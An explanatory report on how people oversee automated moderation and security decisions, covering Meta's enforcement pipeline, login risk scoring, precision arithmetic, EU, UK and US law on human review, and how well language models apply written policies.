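# Human Oversight of AI Decisions in Security and Platform Governance

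## What does human oversight of an AI decision consist of?

Online platforms, AI companies and corporate security teams use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether a post stays up, whether an account stays open, whether a login goes through, and which security alert an analyst reads first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. This definition covers someone who drafts a rule about graphic violence, someone who approves a single removal, and someone who hears a complaint a week later, though their power over any one decision differs greatly.

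This section is about enforcement decisions, which are decisions to remove or restrict content, close an account, block an action, or leave things as they are. On the large platforms, people now make only a minority of these decisions. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of the content decisions of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that machines make most moderation decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) goes further, stating that within a defined scope, automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review, and that people now measure the results instead of deciding cases. What those people can still change depends on the stage of the process at which they act. Following one post and one login through the whole process is the easiest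 way to see this.

### One post, from rule to appeal

In 2023 a user of one of Meta's platforms posted a video of a strike during Israel's military operations in Gaza. The Oversight Board later took up the post as the Al-Shifa Hospital case.

Several groups of people had influenced the outcome before the user uploaded anything. Meta's policy staff had written the Community Standards, the company's rules on what users may publish. Reviewers had judged earlier posts, and Meta had trained its models on those judgments. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), these models, called classifiers, predict whether a piece of content is, say, hate speech or graphic violence. Separate software then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human review team.

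A single mistake in labelling examples can affect many later decisions. Meta stores images and videos that reviewers have already judged in Media Matching Service banks. When a new upload matches an item in a bank, the software applies the earlier judgment to it. A reviewer once mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and Meta's systems then removed the image from large numbers of posts. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and that 98% of those appeals succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case came to the Board.

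Some designs include checks on the labels that people assign. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides new posts by a vote among similar past cases. Twenty senior moderators label the first set of cases over five rounds, and in each round a random 10% of the labels go through double-blind review. Moderators also have to relabel old cases when the policy changes, because the change can make their labels wrong.

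Someone also has to choose the threshold, which is the classifier score at which the software acts. As part of its first response to the conflict, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under four of its policies. Lower thresholds would catch more violating posts, but according to the Board, the change also led to drastic removal of posts that broke no rule. Whoever chose the new thresholds affected more posts than any reviewer could, without looking at each one.

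The platform removed the hospital video based on a classifier score and decided the user's appeal the same way. No person reviewed the post at either step. The Board later overturned the removal.

The software could instead have sent the post to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through an individual queue. Unclear posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard cases to policy specialists. Meta orders the work by severity, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so posts that rank low on all three have to wait. A user's report does not guarantee human review. If the software can analyse the reported content, it either takes action or takes none, without a reviewer.

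### One login

Suppose an employee signs in to her company's systems from a hotel abroad, and the company uses Microsoft Entra ID Protection to score logins for risk. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, the service analyses hundreds of signals in real time and estimates the probability that the account's owner did not authorise the login. A second component then applies the company's own rules to the resulting risk level and lets her in, blocks her, makes her log in again, or asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on her phone.

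An administrator set the login's threshold, which is the risk level at which a user must enter a code. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* explains that a rule that applies only at high risk interrupts fewer employees but ignores low and medium risks, so it may let an attacker in. Blocking sometimes stops honest users from doing their work. Microsoft recommends requiring a second proof of identity at medium or high risk.

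When the employee enters her code, the service closes the event, and Microsoft notes that she does not need to contact the help desk or an administrator. If she had never registered a second proof, she would stay locked out until an administrator stepped in. Entering the code is the closest thing the login has to an appeal, and software decides it in seconds. It can do so because the dispute is about a fact, whether the person at the keyboard owns the account, and a code is decent evidence of that. The hospital video has no comparable process, because whether it broke a rule depends on what the rule means and what the post was for, and its author cannot prove either by entering a code.

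An administrator can afterwards open a report of the past month's risky logins and mark one as compromised or safe. They can also choose "dismiss" if the signals were real but harmless, such as those from a security test the company ordered. Microsoft uses these verdicts to adjust later detection. The system can also close a case without an administrator, and Microsoft then marks it ["AI confirmed sign-in safe"](#) in its reports.

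If an attacker gets in, Microsoft Defender, a separate security product, can disable the compromised account during the attack. The company's security team finds out afterward and, Microsoft says, can undo the action.

### What "a human is involved" can mean

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a test for the two most common terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution, which the paper compares to a gate. A human is on the loop if the system decides by default and the person can prevent, modify or override the result, which the paper compares to a switch. An older scale of automation places the two at neighbouring levels. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the person is absent,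 the computer does nothing under the approval rule but carries out its suggestion under the veto rule.

Customers can sometimes choose in a settings menu whether software needs human approval before it acts. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes full automation, in which the software acts by itself on anything it classifies as malicious, and semi-automation, in which some actions wait for approval.

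Two other kinds of human involvement come after the decision. In review after the fact, a person re-examines a decision that has taken effect, usually because someone appealed, and can reverse it. In an audit, a person examines a sample of decisions to assess how well the system works, and the findings inform later rules, labels and thresholds.

| Where a person acts | When | What the person can change | Kind of involvement |
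|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Before any case arrives | All later decisions, none in particular | Setting rules in advance |
| Labelling examples | Before, and again when the policy changes | The model's later scores, or every copy of one image | Setting rules in advance |
| Setting the threshold | Before, and at each revision | How readily the system acts | Setting rules in advance |
| Approving an action | Before it takes effect | This decision, which cannot proceed without approval | Human in the loop |
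| Intervening | While the system acts | This decision, which proceeds if nobody steps in | Human on the loop |
| Hearing an appeal | After it takes effect | This decision, if the affected person complains | Review after the fact |
| Auditing a sample | After it takes effect | Mostly future decisions | Audit |

Other writers define these categories differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Baum and Laux count both periodic review and advance rule-setting as being on the loop, while granting that neither can change an individual decision before it takes effect. Appeals are hard to place in their scheme, because an appeal comes too late to stop a decision but can still change it. Their own point that the label depends on the process being described resolves this difficulty. A reviewer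 who must sign off every appeal is in the loop for appeals, but may have played no part in the original removals.

Readers learn very little from the claim that a human is involved. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes a typical definition of "human in the loop", which asks only for human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's use in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise an attack or other grave step, and to machine learning, where people's input trains the model. By the machine-learning standard, the hospital video had humans in the loop even though nobody looked at the post, because people wrote the policy, labelled the training examples and chose the threshold.

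Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person exercises judgment, either. Baum and Laux would not call someone who clicks "approve" on everything an overseer. Such routine approval is a real concern because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A system that sorts posts or logins can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or miss a real violation or attack (a false negative). Recall is the share of all real violations that the system catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the system flags, but a system can have a very low false positive rate and still have very poor precision.

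Suppose a platform receives 1 billion items, of which 0.1% violate its policy. The system catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else.

| | System flags it | System passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995,000 | 994,005,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 5,985,000 | 994,015,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The system raises about 5.99 million flags, and 990,000 of them, or 16.5%, are right. Over the whole billion it gives the correct answer 99.5% of the time, and about five in six of its flags are still false. The reason is that harmless items outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so half a percent of the harmless pile is about five times as large as the entire violating pile. With *b* for the base rate (the share of items that violate), *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

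$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

If 1% of items were violations, two thirds of the same system's flags would be correct. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate and the same recall, its engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.011%.

At one minute per item, people would need about 99,750 hours, or roughly 12,500 eight-hour shifts, to review the flags. If the billion items arrive every day, the platform needs that many shifts every day. Without the system, people would need nearly 17 million hours to read everything. This difference is the main argument for automation, and it is hard to dispute at this scale.

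The timing of human review determines who is affected by the 4,995,000 false positives. If reviewers check flagged posts before removal, the errors take up staff time, provided the reviewers recognise them. If the system removes everything it flags, users lose their wrongly flagged posts, and humans review only the cases that are appealed, if even those. Raising the threshold would reduce wrongful removals but let more violations through. Many platforms mix these approaches, automating some cases and sending others to people.

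*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with showing that where intrusions are very rare, even an excellent detector produces overwhelmingly false alerts. It also reports measurements by Yang and colleagues at one security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these corresponded to true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that failed to compromise anything, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business explanation. That last group matters for the definitions because the detection rule worked as its author intended, but the alert was still no use to anyone. The proportions at other centres may differ.

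With queues of that size, some alerts go unanswered. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) therefore tracks an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision. Queues for human approval have the same weakness. If a post stays visible while it waits for a reviewer, a backlog has the same effect as deciding to leave it up.

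Precision improves when a system acts only on a narrow set of well-supported cases. The detectors behind Microsoft's automatic containment of attacks combine many signals before the system acts, and the company claims they have a precision of 99% or better. Detectors with high precision can still miss many attacks.

The rarity of violations also makes audits slow. In the worked example, the system passes 994 million items and misses 10,000 violations among them, about one in 99,400. An auditor sampling those items at random would need about 1,650 hours, on average, to find each missed violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method in which a language model labels most of the sample and trained people validate selected parts of it. The labels are used only for measurement and trigger no action against anyone's post. Such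 an audit can still inherit the faults of the system it measures. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that the people who produce the quality figure share a rulebook, a training pipeline and tools with the system, so they may have no way to notice if the rulebook is wrong.

### From user reports to language models

In Facebook's early years, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020), users reported posts they found inappropriate, and staff reviewed the reports and removed individual posts that broke the rules. A person made every removal decision, and a violation that nobody reported generally stayed up.

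Classifiers let platforms look for violations without waiting for user reports. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the pipeline that became standard: staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label examples, engineers train a model on the labels, and the model flags new content. The model learns the policy only through the annotators' labels, so their disagreements end up in the training data. By November 2024, Meta said that its technology removed most violating content before anyone reported it. Its reviewers had once spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, but Meta now wanted them to work on severe, viral, novel and complex posts, where it thought people tended to decide better than technology.

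Large language models shorten the pipeline because staff can put the policy in the model's instructions and ask whether a post breaks it, without first building a labelled dataset. Running such a model on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) finds that platforms typically reserve these models for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment, which smaller models handle badly. Meta was assigning much the same cases to people in 2024. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* described a plan to move enforcement to more advanced AI wherever it consistently beat the existing methods in testing. People would still write the policies, train and check the models, and make the most consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

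## What does the law require a person to do?

Meta plans to have people decide final appeals over disabled accounts. This is a company policy that Meta could drop, but for users in the European Union, part of it is also a legal duty. Under EU law, software can make nearly any first decision about a post, but the platform must involve qualified staff once the user complains. A separate rule on personal data restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some security systems from December 2027. The United Kingdom has kept a looser form of the data rule. US federal law has no general equivalent of any of these rules.

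### What a platform owes its users under the DSA

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, does not require a person to review a post before the platform removes it. The Act's safeguards mostly apply after removal.

If a platform removes a video that a woman in Lyon posted, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons no later than when the restriction starts. The platform must tell her what it did, which facts it relied on, and which law or platform rule it thinks she broke. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the video or deciding to remove it, and explain how she can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform demotes content or suspends payments, but not when it restricts bulk commercial spam. The platform does not have to disclose the classifier's score or threshold, so she may learn that software removed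 her video but not how far the score was from the threshold.

Article 16 requires a similar disclosure to people who report posts. If the platform used automated means to handle a report, it must say so when it tells the person its decision.

Article 15 requires a platform to publish a report on its moderation as a whole at least once a year. The report must describe the platform's automated tools, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list the safeguards applied. It must also state how many complaints the platform received and how many decisions it reversed. The largest platforms must report twice a year, break the accuracy indicators down by EU language, and disclose how many moderators they have for each language.

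The Act does not define accuracy or error, so companies have considerable discretion in how they report them. A company running the system in the earlier worked example could truthfully publish its 99.5% accuracy and leave out that most of its flags are false.

If the woman in Lyon thinks the platform got it wrong, Article 20 (reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*) gives her at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Users can contest removals, reduced visibility, suspended accounts and blocked earnings, and someone who reported a post can contest the platform's decision to leave it up. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must always send the complainant a decision with reasons and mention the out-of-court dispute bodies, which can review the case but cannot bind the platform.

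The DSA requires a person to take part only when a platform handles complaints. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

Under a separate provision of the Act, services should let users choose a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools, according to *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these provisions. The person who answers does not need to have any power over the removal.

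### Must a person decide each complaint?

Lawyers disagree about what Article 20(6) requires. It could mean that a person must decide each complaint, perhaps with help from software, or that staff must supervise a complaint system that may decide individual complaints by itself.

In the case of the hospital video, software handled both the removal and the appeal. If the law requires a person to decide each complaint, a platform that did the same to an EU user today would break it. If the law requires only supervision, the platform could reply that qualified staff had designed the appeal process, checked samples of its output and corrected it when it went wrong.

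In a written question titled *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces the "prohibition" on deciding complaints solely by automated means. That word does not settle the dispute, because both sides accept that there is a prohibition. They disagree about how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer solely automated.

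The best argument that the law requires a human decision rests on its wording. Staff must supervise the decisions "referred to in paragraph 5", which are the individual, reasoned decisions that platforms send to complainants. If software reads a complaint, rejects it and writes the reply, it is hard to see which part of that decision was not automated. A supervisor who checks a sample of a few hundred decisions the following week contributes nothing to that decision, though the check may improve later ones.

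The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the other reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They point out that "supervision" suggests a higher-level role than deciding. They also rely on Recital 58 of the DSA's explanatory preamble, under which complaint systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". They read this as requiring review of the systems, not necessarily of each complaint.

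EU copyright law gives some further support to the view that Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act does not require a person to review each contested removal. Under Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, when a user complains about a blocked upload, the decision to block it "shall be subject to human review". Legislators could have used that wording in Article 20(6), but did not. However, Recital 58 of the Act contains almost the same wording, which suggests that they had something similar in mind.

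Griffin and Stallman also think that human review of every complaint is impractical. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. The strength of this objection depends on how many users complain. If users contested 1% of those removals and each complaint took five minutes, YouTube would need roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than the 15,000 moderators Facebook had, according to the same essay. If users contested 10%, YouTube would need about 20,000, and the objection would be much harder to answer.

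They also worry that overworked reviewers will approve whatever the software decided. The DSA contains almost no rules on reviewers' pay, training or working conditions, so a platform could meet a strict duty with people who glance at each complaint for a few seconds. Griffin and Stallman would prefer policy experts to study representative samples and feed corrections back into the system. But they would still generally let anyone who loses an entire account appeal to a person, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts.

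This is a sensible account of good supervision but a weaker interpretation of Article 20(6), because it gives the words "not solely" very little effect. As a compromise, software could sort the complaints and draft the answers, and a person with the power to change each answer could sign it off. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on what the person does before signing, and courts have already faced this question under data protection law.

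### When token review counts as no review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

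In December 2023, the Court's ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) made it harder for a company to escape the prohibition by placing an employee at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant's protection would have had a gap, because the agency would owe her nothing for only preparing the score and the lender would not know how it was calculated.

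SCHUFA was about credit, but its reasoning can extend to moderation. If reviewers nearly always follow the classifier's flag, a court could treat the flag as the decision. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement also does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already applied this standard in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its own risk staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and on the evidence their role was little more than symbolic. The court treated the deactivations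 as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how its system had reached them.

Uber lost largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. A company that records what each reviewer looked at, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software would be in a stronger position. The judgment does not specify how much review would have been enough.

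The social media platform X reduced the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. In July 2024, in Mekić v. X, the Amsterdam District Court found that this was an automated decision and that it significantly affected him, because he used the account for his work. In a parallel judgment, the court found that X had also breached the DSA by failing to give him proper reasons or an adequate point of contact.

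Article 22 does not necessarily cover every removed comment. One could argue that each removal has a legal effect because it changes what the user may do under their contract with the platform, but many removals are trivial by ordinary standards. Closing an account that someone uses to earn a living falls under Article 22 much more clearly than hiding one reply does.

Under Article 22's exceptions, a company may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When it relies on an authorising law, that law sets the safeguards.

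When software closes a user's account, the platform's duties therefore depend on which exception it relies on. If the DSA is the authorising law, the user gets the complaint procedure in Article 20, and the argument over Article 20(6) arises again. If the platform relies on its contract instead, the user is entitled to human intervention, however that argument is resolved.

A company cannot rely on the contract exception for decisions based on posts that reveal someone's politics, religion, health or sexuality. It needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. A great many of the posts that platforms moderate reveal such information.

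### Has the EU changed Article 22?

It had not done so by late November 2026, although a proposal is under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package would change the contract exception, among other things. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

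The disagreement is about the word "necessary". On a strict view, automation is not necessary for a contract if a person could reasonably make the same decision. Under the Commission's version, a company could automate the decision even if a person could make it. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it.

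The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seemed at first to reject the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop them. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its Recital 38 contains the looser test of necessity. Under that test, a company would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated tools, but would not have to compare any of them with a human reviewer.

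For platforms, this would mainly affect when a person gets involved. The contract exception would become easier to use, but users it covered would keep their right to human intervention after the decision.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 and its case law continue to apply.

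### Oversight under the AI Act

The DSA and the GDPR attach duties to decisions. The AI Act attaches them to systems, and its rules on human oversight cover only those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
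- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The organisation that uses the system has to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Amsterdam court found nearly the same things missing at Uber, but this duty applies before anything has gone wrong.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. It requires that overseers be made aware of the problem, but it sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes they must catch. A company could warn its staff about over-reliance and give them an override button, and they might still almost never use it.

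The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

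Many of the tools security teams use do not count as high-risk under the Act. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes remote biometric identification, certain police tools for assessing evidence or the risk that someone will offend, systems that assess security risks posed by people crossing borders, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that last group, so a system that sorts security alerts for a power company would normally fall outside it.

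The hotel login from the earlier example would probably fall outside the list too, because checking that someone is who they claim to be is not remote biometric identification, even if the check uses a face scan. Annex III also exempts tools for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. Software that looks for disloyal or careless employees is harder to classify, because the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Whether it includes such a product depends on what the developer intends the product for.

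Platform moderation is not on the list. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but the final agreement left them out. The Commission can extend the list later. For now, a classifier that removes millions of posts falls under the DSA and the GDPR but not Article 14.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The EU split the AI part of the Omnibus from the rest and adopted it in mid-2026. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* reports that this part is already in force and has postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for Annex III uses start first, on 2 December 2027. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus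 on AI* (2026). The duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When a company judges whether involvement was meaningful, it has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

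An Uber-style review would probably fail this test too. In the EU, a company that fails needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, or the decision is unlawful. In the UK, it may usually go ahead if it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. The older restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or religion. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to run a complaints procedure for users whose posts they remove, but it does not require a person to decide the complaint.

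In the United States, a platform can generally remove a post or close an account without involving a person. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. The Supreme Court's reasoning in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) treated curating a feed as protected expression, which may also make it harder for a state to dictate how platforms reach these decisions.

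Some states regulate automated decisions in other fields. California's privacy regulations contain a test that looks much like the European one. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These rules cover matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but not content moderation.

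The main federal law on removing posts, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, emphasizes speed. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent, and it must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law covers AI-generated fakes as well as real images. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for removal requests.

Two days is long enough for a person to review one request, but the Act gives platforms little reason to require that review. A platform that leaves an unlawful image up risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. Victims have a strong case for fast removal, but someone could use the same procedure to take down a lawful picture. The Act gives the person who posted it no appeal and does not require anyone to review the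 removal. American copyright law, by contrast, lets an uploader send a counter-notice, after which the platform normally restores the material unless the claimant sues.

| Law | Decision covered | What a person must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 17 and 20 | Removing or restricting posts, suspending accounts, blocking earnings; leaving up a reported post (Article 20 only) | Nothing at first; qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be solely automated | Reasons for restrictions, free complaint, out-of-court dispute body, court |
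| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Review with real authority to change the outcome, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise the safeguards in the authorising law |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Use of high-risk systems, not including platform moderation | Oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it; two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Complaint to the supervising authority; for most Annex III uses, an explanation of significant decisions |
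| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | Information, representations, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removing intimate images published without consent | Nothing specific; the platform must act within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission enforcement against platforms that fail to remove; no appeal for the person who posted |

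## Can an AI system interpret a written policy?

Lawyers can read the same text of Article 20(6) and disagree about what "supervision" means. Reviewers face this problem with platform policies every day, and so does any software that replaces them. Current language models apply a policy's clear rules to clear posts fairly well, but they are much less reliable when the rules contain exceptions and conditions. People also disagree about posts where a policy leaves real doubt, so there may be no agreed answer to score a model against.

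### One rule and three posts

Suppose a platform has the rule "Users may not threaten, praise or encourage violence against people", and three posts arrive:

- A man writes to his former partner that he is coming to her house tonight to stab her.
- A newspaper reports on a shooting and quotes a supporter of the gunman, who calls him a hero.
- A teenager posts two lines of a rap song in which the singer boasts about shooting a rival.

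Deciding the case of the threat only requires applying the rule as written. A reviewer just has to notice that the post threatens violence against a person, and nobody would seriously dispute what "threaten" means here.

The newspaper's post contains praise for violence, and the rule does not specify whose praise counts, so on a literal reading the platform should remove it. But the rule presumably exists to stop people from building support for attacks, and the newspaper is informing its readers about one. The reviewer has to interpret the rule, using its purpose to decide what "praise" covers. An explicit exception for news would help, though someone would still have to decide whether an account that repeats a gunman's slogans every day is a news outlet.

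The lyric is harder to judge because knowing the rule's purpose is not enough. The post is harmless if the teenager is a fan of the singer, but the same two lines are a taunt, and possibly a threat, if a local boy was shot last week and the teenager has tagged his family. The reviewer needs facts from outside the post, and may also need to know how the platform has treated lyrics before. If the platform has never decided a case like this, the decision sets a precedent.

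In one case the Oversight Board reviewed, Meta's classifier removed an Instagram image that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's nudity rule already had an exception for breast cancer awareness, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, but the software failed to recognise them. After the Board's advice, Meta improved its detection of such signals. Over 30 days in 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed.

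In the other case, a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", and Meta removed the comment as a negative claim about someone's character. The Oversight Board accepted that the removal may have been consistent with a strict application of the bullying rule, but overturned it because Meta had ignored the wider context. Software that read images perfectly would have left the cancer post up, but it might still have removed this comment, because the problem here was applying the rule literally.

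### Learning from labels or from the text

A classifier learns the policy only from labelled posts, so if few of those were song lyrics, its treatment of lyrics will depend on what else they resemble. Staff have to retrain the classifier to change this, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. With a language model, they can add a sentence to the prompt saying that lyrics are allowed unless the user aims them at someone. They then need to test whether the model follows it.

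OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposes having GPT-4 label content by applying a written policy. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours.

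According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained people in OpenAI's own comparison, but well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested. Experts still did much of the interpretation, deciding what an ambiguous rule should mean and writing the answer into the policy, which GPT-4 then applied.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for this purpose that anyone can download and run. The user supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The company's much bigger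 general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2%, and an internal tool called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy, and that they are faster and cheaper. It uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, this kind of reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

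A third design relies on precedents. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the voting system from the first section, used at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They built it partly because a language model given the same post and prompt twice may return different decisions, particularly in borderline cases. Their system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

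### How well do models follow the policy they are given?

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers gave the models versions of the policy ranging from bare definitions of each label to the full text with reasons, rules and exceptions.

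One set consisted of 1,000 posts chosen at random, of which fewer than 30 broke a rule. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy, found about two thirds of these, and 55% of its flags were right. Bluesky's own system raised no false flags but found only 12% of the violations. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

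Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, because fewer than a third of its flags were correct. The sample contained so few violations that finding three more or three fewer would change a model's recall by roughly ten percentage points, but the improvement in coverage is too large to be explained by that. However, a platform that removed everything Gemini flagged would take down about four harmless posts for every five that broke a rule.

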